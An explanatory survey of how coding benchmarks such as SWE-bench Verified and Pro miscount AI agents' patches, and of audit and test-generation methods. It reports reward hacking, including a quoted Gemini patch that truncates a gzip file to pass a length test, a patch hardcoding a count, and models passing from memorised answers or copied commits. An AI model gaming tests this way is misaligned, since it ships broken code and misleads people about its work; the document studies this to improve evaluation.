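OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

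Some models passed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. Passing a test this strict may be better evidence of memory than of programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

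### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This second audit probably dates from around the middle of 2026, since it describes eight months of progress on a benchmark released in September 2025. Over those months, the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent.

An automated filter first checked the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, Codex-based agents examined the code and ran tests, then a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). The reviewers sorted the faults into four kinds.

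| Fault | What is wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They require details that the prompt doesn't mention | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified prompt | It leaves out requirements that the tests enforce | Patches that do what the prompt asks fail |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |
| Misleading prompt | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the prompt fail |

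Models can pass tasks that are classed as broken. A model that passes 80.3 percent of the 731 tasks must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents' review found broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers found broken. Weak tests would explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses at unstated details might explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also took solutions from the projects' commit histories, and that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for this reason.

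The LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. This range is somewhat lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it doesn't count tasks whose tests are too weak.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include the audit's results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) automate part of this work in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, using agents to find hidden assumptions and fragile grading in individual tasks. Removing faulty tasks stops them from penalising correct patches, but fair tasks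 with weak tests remain, and wrong patches that pass those tests still count as successes.

### Finding the wrong patches that passed

The simplest remedy for weak tests is to write more of them. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and another subset, SWE-bench Lite. When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were too weak. The team found 36 tasks with inadequate tests and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct. They found some of the 345 only by correcting SWE-bench's test-log parser.

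In one of these tasks, the agent has to make the plotting library Seaborn handle missing data when it fits a curve to lists of *x* and *y* values. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passes the original test because that test has the same number of gaps in each list, but a user whose data has a gap only in *x* gets an error.

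*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) presents PatchDiff, a tool that prompts a language model with the agent's patch and the reference patch to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6 percent of the 877 passing patches that the researchers had also run against all of the developers' tests.

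A patch can behave differently and still be correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. Half of the wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. For example, Sympy had been rejecting ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The agent's patch skipped the check in that mode, so Sympy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. From the inspection and the developers' tests, the researchers estimate that 11.0 percent of the passing patches were wrong.

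Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, reached a much higher figure, with new tests rejecting 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents (19.8 percent). GPT-5 writes the tests in two stages, before the system receives any agent's patch. It first writes tests for code that the reference patch affects but the existing tests don't run. It then makes subtly wrong versions of the reference patch that still pass, and writes tests to catch them. Under the new tests, the top agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place.

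Tests made from a reference patch can also check for incidental details of that patch. The researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 where the new tests did this, and corrected those tests. Excluding those 53 tasks altogether lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2 percent. Some of the remaining rejections are still debatable. One Django task is to change how the software passes a password to another program, and the reference patch converts the password to text first. The new tests use a number as the password, which 25 patches can't handle. The conversion is sensible, but it isn't mentioned in the request as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it.

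### What makes a new test fair

TestJack is an attempt to combine PatchDiff's attention to each patch with automatic decisions about which differences are faults. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, begin with three sets of behaviour. *B*(*T*) is what the benchmark's tests check, *B*(*P*) is what the prompt requires, and *B*(*G*) is what the reference patch actually does. In a well-made task, each set contains the one before it:

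*B*(*T*) ⊆ *B*(*P*) ⊆ *B*(*G*).

In the shop's order importer, the tests check that a blank quantity doesn't raise an error and that "12" still works. The request also requires a blank to count as 0 and implies that "1O" must still raise an error. Suppose the narrower patch is the reference and also logs a line for every blank. The log line belongs to *B*(*G*) but not to *B*(*P*), because nobody asked for it.

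A patch that passes the tests can still be wrong about anything in *B*(*P*) that lies outside *B*(*T*). A new test counts against the patch only if it meets three conditions:

1. It checks something the prompt requires, whether the prompt states it or implies it together with the project's documented behaviour.
2. It passes on the reference patch.
3. It fails on the agent's patch.

A test that requires an error for "1O" meets all three conditions if the requirement counts as implied. A test for the log line meets only the last two, so it would unfairly reject a patch for not copying the reference. If the auditor misread the request and wrote a test expecting a blank to count as 1, the reference would fail, and the auditor would discard the test. Yao and colleagues call a test that meets all three conditions a witness, and they count a run as refuted if there is at least one witness against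 it.

### How an audit works

GPT-5.5, running in Codex, carries out each audit in five steps:

1. It sets up three copies of the project: one with the agent's patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither. If a benchmark test passes on the unpatched copy, passing it is no evidence that the agent added the requested behaviour.
2. It breaks the prompt into separate requirements. For each one, it records whether the benchmark's tests check it and whether the agent's patch implements it.
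3. It searches the patch for code that the tests never run, for signs of reward hacking such as stored answers, and for ordinary faults. It can also make small deliberate errors in the code. If the tests still pass, they don't check the behaviour that the error changed.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that should fail on the agent's patch and pass on the reference patch. It has up to three rounds to get this right.
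5. It writes a report that explains the fault, the requirement it violates, and why the benchmark's tests missed it.

A second agent then reviews each new test and rejects any that checks for something the prompt doesn't require, such as the exact wording of an error message. If the coding agent's patch fails one of the remaining tests, anyone can rerun the test and see the failure, which is an advantage over asking a model for its opinion of the patch.

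Implied requirements are harder to judge because what seems obvious to the task's author may not be obvious to a reader. Yao and colleagues use the tested models as a sample of readers. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its passing runs on the task fail the new test. If more than half of the models skip a requirement that the prompt never states, TestJack attributes the failures to the prompt and doesn't count them against any run.

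### A compressed file cut to length

The clearest example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks. The task involves saving snapshots in wazero, a program that runs WebAssembly code, and compressing them in the common gzip format. One of the benchmark's tests compares the lengths of two compressed results and requires one to be shorter. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patch contained this:

```go
if len(compData) >= len(baseComp) && len(baseComp) > 0 {
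    compData = compData[:len(baseComp)-1]
    // Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible...
}
```

If the baseline is 1,000 bytes long and the new result is 1,040, the code keeps the first 999 bytes and discards the last 41. The test compares 999 with 1,000 and passes. But the discarded bytes include some of the data, as well as the checksum and the record of the original length that end a gzip file. A program that tries to restore the snapshot will find a damaged file. One more test, which builds a snapshot and decompresses it, would expose the fault.

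The comment leaves little doubt about the purpose of that code, but the purpose is less clear in a run on SWE-bench Pro. The task, from the Open Library website, concerns moving readers' notes from one book record to another and counting the notes that cannot be moved. The benchmark's test has exactly one such note, and GPT-5.6 Sol's patch reports 1 however many there are. Yao and colleagues present this as reward hacking but make no claim about intent, since the prompt's example mentions "one failure".

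Other refuted patches are incomplete. Navidrome, a music server, needed a new database column for the locations of album artwork. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that used the column but never created it. SWE-bench Pro graded the task with a single test, which checks only that the scanner finds a file called `cover.jpg`. Several older tests in the project failed on this patch because the column was missing, but the benchmark didn't run them.

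### How many passing runs failed the audit

Yao and colleagues audited runs by recent Claude Opus, GPT and Gemini models. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on each task in the two SWE-bench sets, and used runs published by the creators of the other benchmarks for the rest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Passing runs | Refuted | Share refuted | Resolve rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
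| SkillsBench | 13 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 2 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All five | 1,359 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

DeepSWE supplies four fifths of the refuted runs, so the overall rate of 34.4 percent mostly reflects that one benchmark. SWE-Marathon has the highest rate, but it comes from only 28 runs of two tasks. The DeepSWE result is surprising because its tests are handwritten, specifically to avoid the weak ones that come with pull requests. The size of its tasks may explain the result, since larger tasks may give an agent more requirements to miss.

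The figure for SWE-bench Pro suggests that OpenAI's audit undercounted weak tests. OpenAI's engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks, and the agents' review found it in 4.1 percent. Each task had at most two passing runs, so the 219 refuted runs must come from at least 110 tasks, or 15 percent. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are unlikely to reveal tests that are too easy to pass.

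The 7.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified is well below the 19.8 percent that SWE-ABS rejected. This may be partly because the patches came from different agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than any model in the SWE-ABS study. SWE-ABS also derives its expected results from the reference patch, so TestJack's reviewer might throw out some of its rejections. Yao and colleagues compared the two methods only on the other three benchmarks, so it isn't clear how much each reason matters.

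On those three, SWE-ABS caught only 9.9 percent of the runs that TestJack's audit had refuted. This measure treats TestJack's verdicts as correct, which is a little unfair to SWE-ABS. But TestJack's own tests caught only 13.4 percent when the auditor wrote them without seeing any patches. Many faults are hard to foresee without the patch. One DeepSWE task is to let programs in a small scripting language assign values to a list in reverse order. An agent's patch wrote each value into the list before reading the next one, which works when the values come from a different list. It fails when a program assigns a list to itself, a case few people would think to test before seeing the code. Assigning the list 1, 2, 3, 4 to itself in reverse gives 1, 2, 2, 1 instead of 4, 3, 2, 1.

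### Sharing tests between runs

Going by the published costs, a full audit of all 2,931 passing runs on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon cost about $26,000, or roughly $9 per run. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, which reuses each test on every other run of the same task.

TestJack starts by comparing the prompt with the benchmark's tests and writing new tests for any gaps. It then picks a passing run at random, audits it in full, and tries any witness it finds on all the remaining runs. It repeats this up to three times per task.

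One DeepSWE task asks for a way to store cookies in httpx, a Python library for web requests. Yao and colleagues collected runs of this task, 42 of which had passed. The first stage produced nine tests, two of which caught faults and refuted 11 runs. In nine of those 11, the new cookie store worked when a program attached it to a whole session but crashed when the program used it for a single request. The benchmark had tested only sessions. Three full audits then added four tests, which refuted 13 more runs and left 18 unrefuted. One of the audited patches sent protected cookies over a type of connection that the prompt did not allow.

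Across all three benchmarks, the cheaper version cost about $4,000 and caught 72.4 percent of the runs that the full audit had refuted. But it also refuted many that the full audit had not.

| Passing runs on the three benchmarks | Number |
|---|---|
| Refuted by both versions | 916 |
| Refuted only by the full audit | 349 |
| Refuted only by the cheaper version | 947 |
| Refuted by neither | 719 |

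Only 49.2 percent of the cheaper version's refutations agree with the full audit. If the extra 947 refutations are right, the full audit missed nearly half of the faulty runs it examined. The reviewing agent approved many tests that correct patches can fail if they are wrong. Yao and colleagues mainly blame underspecified prompts, which suggests that many of the 947 are wrong or at least unfair. Their explanation also casts some doubt on the full audit, because the same kind of reviewer approves its tests. Unfair tests should distort the full audit less, since each one counts against only one run instead of every run that fails it.

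### How far to trust the refutations

The main weakness of the 34.4 percent figure is that one model, GPT-5.5, did the auditing, and Yao and colleagues report no human check of a random sample of the 1,545 refutations. They examine a few cases closely, but those can't establish an error rate. PatchDiff gives reason for caution, because people who looked carefully at the differences it found could not judge two thirds of them. TestJack's reviewer rejected some tests, but nobody has measured how often its decisions are right.

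The method also depends on the reference patch. If the reference has a fault, a sound test for that fault will fail on it and the auditor will discard the test, so the audit will miss the same fault in any agent's patch. If the prompt is ambiguous, the audit can wrongly fail a patch that follows another reasonable interpretation, because the auditor keeps only tests that fit the reference's interpretation.

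This happened with a DeepSWE task for Textual, a library for building text-based interfaces. The prompt requires a flag that shows whether a log window is "following the end" of its text, but doesn't define the flag for when automatic scrolling is off. In the reference patch, the flag is false in that case. All 30 audited runs made it true whenever the window was showing the last line, which is just as reasonable. All 30 failed a new test based on the reference patch. TestJack's rule for implied requirements detected the problem because every model had made the same choice. By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks and both SWE-Marathon tasks have underspecified prompts.

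The rule can also discount real faults. If most models overlooked the error for "1O" in the order importer, the failure would be attributed to the request and not to the models, even though every patch that missed it would bill customers wrongly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may recognise an implied requirement and skip it anyway, since training on tests does not reward behaviour that no test checks.

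On the two SWE-bench sets, the rule relies on very little evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model tested. If both of its runs missed an implied requirement, then every available model missed it, and under the rule this would count as a fault in the prompt. This may be one reason for the low rate on SWE-bench Verified, though Yao and colleagues don't report how many refutations the rule prevented.

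Finally, TestJack audits only runs that passed, so its lower resolve rates still count a correct patch as a failure if it failed an overly strict test. On SWE-bench Pro, 711 of the 1,462 runs failed. If a tenth of those runs had produced correct patches, the corrected rate would rise from 36.4 to about 41 percent. OpenAI's audit suggests that such cases are common on this benchmark, so 36.4 percent probably underestimates how often the model solved the task.

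The broader finding still holds. The truncated file and the missing database column are plainly faults, and every study that looked for wrong patches among the passing ones found a substantial number, though the exact share is much less certain.

### Audits without a reference patch

In everyday work, a developer asks for a patch because nobody has written one yet, so there is no reference patch to confirm that a new test expects the right result. Yu, Cao and colleagues list this as a limit of SWE-ABS, and it affects TestJack equally. An agent can still write tests from the request alone, but if it misreads the request, nothing would reveal the mistake.

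TestJack's instructions allow an auditor who has no reference patch to rely on an explicit statement in the request, the project's established behaviour, or a small independent program that does the same job. But every benchmark in the study had a reference patch, so the published results don't show how well this works.

Two other parts of the method also depend on having many attempts at the same task. The cheaper version saves money by trying each test on dozens of runs, but a developer usually has only one patch. The rule for implied requirements compares several models' solutions. A developer could instead ask the person who made the request, which would be a better way to settle an ambiguity anyway. Cost is less of an obstacle, since $9 is not much to check an important change carefully.

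For behaviour that should stay the same, the old version of the software can partly replace the reference. Running `read_quantity("1O")` before and after the agent's patch would show that the call no longer raises an error. Running it on a blank would show the same change, which in that case is what the employee asked for. Someone who knows how the shop works still has to decide which change is a fault.

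## Whether agents can write tests that tell good patches from bad (SWEPatchTest)

Agents working from the issue alone rarely write tests that both reject wrong patches and accept correct ones. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran agents' tests on tens of thousands of patches for 619 tasks. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on only 9.21 percent of the tasks.

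### Three tests for one bug

The usual standard for a test written from an issue is that it fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Sympy bug to show why this is not enough. Sympy left out the brackets around a denominator like 1/c, so x/(1/c) came out as x/1/c, which means x divided by c instead of x times c. The reference patch corrected the check that decides when to add brackets. A wrong patch left that check alone and simplified the kind of expression in the issue, so the faulty case no longer came up.

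| Kind of test | What it checks | Old code | Reference patch | Wrong patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | The exact output for two expressions | fails | passes | fails |
| Lax | Only that the output differs from the known wrong text | fails | passes | passes |
| Misaligned | That the output is the simplified form | fails | fails | passes |

The lax test meets the usual standard, but the wrong patch still passes it. An agent might write the misaligned test if it had already settled on the wrong patch.

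Tan and colleagues had an agent running GPT-5-mini write both a patch and a test for each of 433 issues. The patch was wrong on 38.3 percent of the issues and the test on 27.7 percent. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, both would have been wrong on 10.6 percent. Both were wrong on 19.9 percent, or 1.87 times as many. Tan and colleagues suggest that the patch and the test reflect the same misreading of the issue. Some of the excess may also come from hard issues, which make both kinds of error more likely.

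They also gave another agent separately written tests to guide its repairs. Rigorous tests raised the share of issues it solved by 8.5 percentage points, lax tests made no difference, and misaligned tests lowered the share by 3.6 points. *REAgent* (2026), however, found that imperfect tests can improve repair, even though on average only 23 to 46 percent of its system's tests were correct when checked against the reference patches. Both results can hold if the good tests help more than the bad ones hurt.

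### What agents write on their own

Many of the test files that agents write contain few checks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for an issue it went on to solve, they contained an average of 5 assertions and 20 print statements. Printing a value shows the agent what the code did, but the agent has to judge whether the value is right, so a misreading of the issue can go unnoticed.

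Only 3.5 to 9.2 percent of the assertions, depending on the model, allowed a range, accepted an approximate value or required an error. The test that would have caught the fault in the shop's order importer belongs to this group, because it requires an error for "1O".

Writing more tests did not clearly help agents solve issues. GPT-5.2 created test files on 2.4 percent of the issues and solved 71.8 percent, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write a test file, it did so on nearly every issue but still solved 359 of the 500, gaining 27 issues and losing 27 others. Kimi solved 13 fewer issues when told not to write tests, but it processed about half as much input text. None of these differences in issues solved was statistically significant, though a drop of several percentage points for Kimi remains possible.

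### How SWEPatchTest grades a test suite

The 619 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, and cover ten programming languages. Lu and colleagues started with 1,144 tasks and removed those whose official tests looked weak or tied to one solution. They also removed tasks where a panel of agents consistently reproduced the bug, so the remaining tasks are harder than average.

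The researchers then collected patches from 23 models and ran the official tests on each patch. A patch counts as correct if it passed and wrong if it failed. After they removed near-duplicates from each group, 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 wrong ones remained, an average of about 45 correct and 89 wrong per task.

For each task, an agent writes a test suite. The researchers run it on the old code, on the code with the reference patch, and on the code with each of the other patches. They calculate four scores:

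- Reproduction is 1 if the suite fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch, and 0 otherwise.
- Rejection is the share of wrong patches that fail the suite.
- Acceptance is the share of correct patches that pass it.
- Joint success is 1 if reproduction, rejection and acceptance are all 1, and 0 otherwise.

Each published score is the average over all 619 tasks. If a suite reproduces the bug, accepts all 45 correct patches and rejects 88 of the 89 wrong ones, its rejection score is 99 percent but its joint success is 0.

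| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 59.29% | 68.17% | 33.12% |
| Rejection of wrong patches | 88.57% | 85.91% | 80.24% |
| Acceptance of correct patches | 50.20% | 66.76% | 40.64% |
| Tasks with every wrong patch rejected | 47.66% | 32.47% | 49.43% |
| Tasks with every correct patch accepted | 28.59% | 31.34% | 22.94% |
| Joint success | 9.21% | 7.11% | 5.98% |

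Kimi K3's test suites rejected every wrong patch on almost half of the tasks, but they were often so strict or faulty that most correct patches failed too. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest joint success, with 57 tasks to Claude Opus 5's 44, but this lead is not statistically significant.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results also varied a lot by task source. On SWE-bench Multilingual, its suites accepted 79 percent of the correct patches, and it achieved joint success on 16 percent of the tasks. On DeepSWE, its suites rejected 97 percent of the wrong patches but accepted only 34 percent of the correct ones, and it achieved joint success on 3 of the 110 tasks.

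One way to reject fewer correct patches is to check what the code produces instead of how it does so. In a task from the database Redis, a command that expected plain digits received a number in scientific notation. One correct patch changed the code that runs users' scripts, and another changed the library that formats numbers. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both patches, while a test that requires a call to a particular helper function could reject one.

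### Two disputed patches for Caddy

The web server Caddy has a setting called `default_bind`, which lists the network addresses it should use by default. If a user listed more than one address, Caddy failed to read the second and would not start. The fix requested in the issue was to support several addresses and still let individual sites override the setting.

GPT-5.6 Sol's test fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch, but its results differ from those of the official tests on two of the other patches. It ignores the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepts patch 65, which they reject. It also requires an error when the setting is empty, so it rejects patch 13, which the official tests accept. Across all the patches for this task, it rejects 66.2 percent of the wrong ones and accepts 49.1 percent of the correct ones.

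The issue doesn't mention the order of the addresses or an empty setting, so Patch 65 may be good and the official tests too strict. An error for an empty setting would still be sensible.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the official tests can give the wrong result for a patch. Their check of those tests removed only 3 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The TestJack audit found 29 of the same 113 underspecified, so at least 26 underspecified tasks are still in SWEPatchTest. TestJack also refuted more than 40% of the passing DeepSWE runs it examined, so some of the "correct" patches that GPT-5.6 Sol's suites rejected may be faulty.

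Joint success is especially sensitive to such errors because it requires about 133 correct verdicts on an average task. If one in 200 labels, chosen at random, were wrong, about half of the tasks would contain at least one wrong label and even a perfect suite would fail on them, but the average rejection and acceptance rates would hardly change.

### What a pass is worth

The earlier formula for the value of a pass assumed that correct patches always pass. If they pass at a rate *c*, and wrong ones at a rate *a*, it becomes

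P(correct | pass) = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*),

where *p* is again the share of candidates that are correct.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 candidate patches are correct. At GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates, 251 of the correct patches would pass its tests, along with at most 57 of the wrong ones. The 57 is a maximum because Lu and colleagues don't count a test run that crashes or times out as a rejection. About 81 percent of the passing patches would be correct, but the tests would also reject 249 correct patches. If only 200 of the candidates were correct, 52 percent of the passing patches would be correct.

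If half of the candidate patches were correct, then at Claude Opus 5's rates, about 83 percent of the patches that passed its tests would be correct, and the tests would reject only 166 correct patches. By this calculation, it is the better filter, despite its lower joint success.

These averages can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose that the tests for one task accept 80 percent of the correct patches and none of the wrong ones, while the tests for another accept 20 percent of the correct patches and 23 percent of the wrong ones. The averages are almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. But if half of the candidate patches for each task are correct, every patch that passes the first task's tests is correct, while only 47 percent of those that pass the second task's tests are. A developer with one patch and one set of tests can't easily tell which kind of tests they have.

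A pass probably means less still when an agent tests its own patch, because of the shared misreadings.

### When the agent's own test run passes

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, measured how often a patch was wrong when the agent had just seen tests pass. For each of 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a small model with public weights, they ran the hidden tests on the patch as it stood at the first passing test run.

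In 52 percent of these runs, the agent chose the test file or module that the hidden tests belong to, and 28 percent of the patches from those runs failed the hidden tests. When the agent ran other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 40 percent failed. Even in the right file or module, the tests for the fix were hidden from the agent, so a pass might show only that the older behaviour still worked.

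Once a patch passed the visible tests, further work seldom fixed any faults left in it. In mini-SWE-agent, a very simple agent program, the model ran another 18 commands on average after that point, which accounted for 42 percent of the cost of these runs. In 80 to 87 percent of them, it then submitted the same patch. The patch was wrong when it first passed in 25 to 34 percent of the runs, but the agent later corrected it in only 2 to 6 percent of all runs. Because every visible test already passed, the agent had little to help it find the remaining fault.

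Yang and colleagues tried a rule that ends the run once the same patch has passed twice. When they repeated the test on 386 new runs, the rule cut the cost by 23 percent and lowered the resolve rate by 1 point, though they could not rule out a drop of more than 2 points. The resolve rate fell further, by 2.8 points, in the SWE-agent program, where the model more often changed its patch after a pass. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

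### Planting faults to check the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects faults by planting some on purpose. A tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. If a test fails, the suite has caught that fault. The narrower patch for the order importer could look like this:

```python
def read_quantity(text):
    if len(text) == 0:
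        return 0
    return int(text)
```

If the tool changes `return 0` to `return 1`, the shop will bill a blank order as one item. The test from the issue still passes, which reveals that it never looks at the result. If the tool changes `== 0` to `<= 0`, nothing happens, because a text can't have a negative length. No test can catch a harmless change like this, so the score leaves it out:

mutation score = faults caught / (faults planted − harmless ones).

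If the tool plants 40 faults, 4 of them harmless, and the tests catch 27 of the other 36, the score is 27/36, or 75 percent. Harmless faults can be hard to recognise, and no program can do it in every case.

The test-writing tasks in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, use a very crude fault (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026). The graders replace the code under test with a stub that does nothing. The agent's tests have to pass on the real code and fail on the stub.

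Even a strong model can write a test that a stub passes. One task concerns `handle_mail_rule`, a function in the document manager paperless-ngx that processes incoming mail. The stub returns 0. GPT-5.4 tested the function with two messages that the user had already read, so the function had nothing to do. The test checked that the result was 0 and that both messages were still in the mailbox, so the stub passes too. The reference tests use cases where the function has to change something, such as deleting two of three messages.

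Meta uses mutation testing on a much larger scale to guard against privacy bugs. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) had a language model plant faults similar to past privacy bugs in 10,795 classes (units of code) from the company's apps and devices. This produced 9,095 altered versions that passed all the existing tests. A model judged that 4,660 of the alterations were not harmless, and the system wrote 571 new tests that each caught a planted fault. Of these tests, 277 ran only lines that the existing tests already ran, so a tool that looked only for untested lines would have discarded them. In trials with the Messenger and WhatsApp teams, engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed but considered only 36 percent relevant to privacy.

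A high mutation score is limited evidence that a test suite can judge a new patch. The suite can catch every planted fault and still reject correct patches that work differently. Mutation testing also treats the current code as correct. If a developer ran mutation testing on the agent's faulty importer, a test that expects 0 for "1O" would pass and could raise the score. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) finds that the scores can be informative when the code is presumably free of bugs and the tests are meant to catch later regressions.

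Meta's system discards any new test that fails on the change under review, even though the failure may reveal a bug in that change. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a later approach, which treats the failure as a possible sign of a bug if the same test passes on the previous version of the code.

### Do better tests lead to better patches?

Planted faults can also help an agent while it works. In CoHarden, a method by Tan and colleagues, the agent writes a test before it changes any code. After the agent writes a patch, a language model generates up to 12 faulty variants of it. If too many variants pass the new test after failing the previous one, the agent strengthens the test and, if necessary, revises the patch. This repeats for up to five rounds.

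With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden solved 69.4 percent of the 433 issues, compared with 61.4 percent when the same agent wrote a patch and a test without these steps. The average cost rose from $0.56 to $0.84 per issue. With extra rounds of revision but no planted faults, the agent solved only 63.8 percent. When CoHarden skipped writing a test first, it solved 62.4 percent, which fits the idea that a test written alongside a patch can repeat the patch's mistakes.

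Lu and colleagues looked for a similar benefit from training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 1.9 billion tokens (pieces of text) from agents' repair runs. For other versions, they added runs in which an agent wrote tests. They selected these runs either by whether the tests reproduced the bug or by how well the tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. The last three columns give the model's average resolve rate on code repair.

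| Training data | Joint success | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair runs only | 1.29% | 67.53% | 55.08% | 46.56% |
| Plus 2 billion tokens, chosen by reproduction | 2.26% | 69.47% | 62.05% | 48.97% |
| Plus 2 billion tokens, chosen by accepting and rejecting patches | 3.23% | 70.24% | 63.02% | 49.18% |
| Plus 4 billion tokens, chosen by accepting and rejecting patches | 3.88% | 71.84% | 63.30% | 50.70% |

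Repair improved on all three benchmarks, but most of the gain came with the first batch of test-writing runs. For the same amount of data, choosing runs with better tests added only 0.2 to 1.0 points, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether that difference was significant. They also did not train a model on an extra 2 billion tokens of repair runs for comparison, so part of the improvement may have come from more training.

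## Checking against a reference program, general rules and proofs (a C compiler and 123 libraries)

A test needs a right answer to compare against, and an agent that has misread the request is likely to get that answer wrong too. A trusted program that does the same job can supply the answer instead, or the test can check a general rule, such as "decompressing a compressed file returns the original". A machine-checked proof can show that a rule holds for every input within stated limits. Each of these methods has found faults that ordinary tests missed, though somebody still has to pick the right program or rule.

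### A C compiler written by 16 agents

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Carlini works at Anthropic and co-wrote ImpossibleBench. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three kinds of processor and passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

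A script started a new session whenever one ended, and the agents chose their own tasks, so the tests largely determined what they did. Carlini warns that the checks must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem." He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built real open-source programs, and added tests when he saw what the agents were getting wrong. The real programs mattered because the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

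Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini set up continuous integration with stricter rules so that new commits could not break existing code. He also gave the agents a fast mode that runs a random 1 or 10 percent of the tests. The sample differs between agents but stays the same for each agent, so an agent can notice when a test that used to pass starts to fail.

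Even so, when Carlini tried to fix the compiler's remaining faults, new features and bug fixes frequently broke what already worked. Strict checks can keep a bad change out of the code, but the agent still has to write a good one.

### Using GCC to find the faulty file

The test suites contained hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. But compiling the Linux kernel was one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

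Carlini solved this with GCC, the long-established open-source C compiler. A new script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it didn't, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again. If the new compiler got one file wrong in a selection of 100, the script could find it in at most seven more builds by halving the group each time. Different selections exposed different bugs, so the agents could work in parallel again. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled both files in a particular pair, so finding them took a further search for such pairs.

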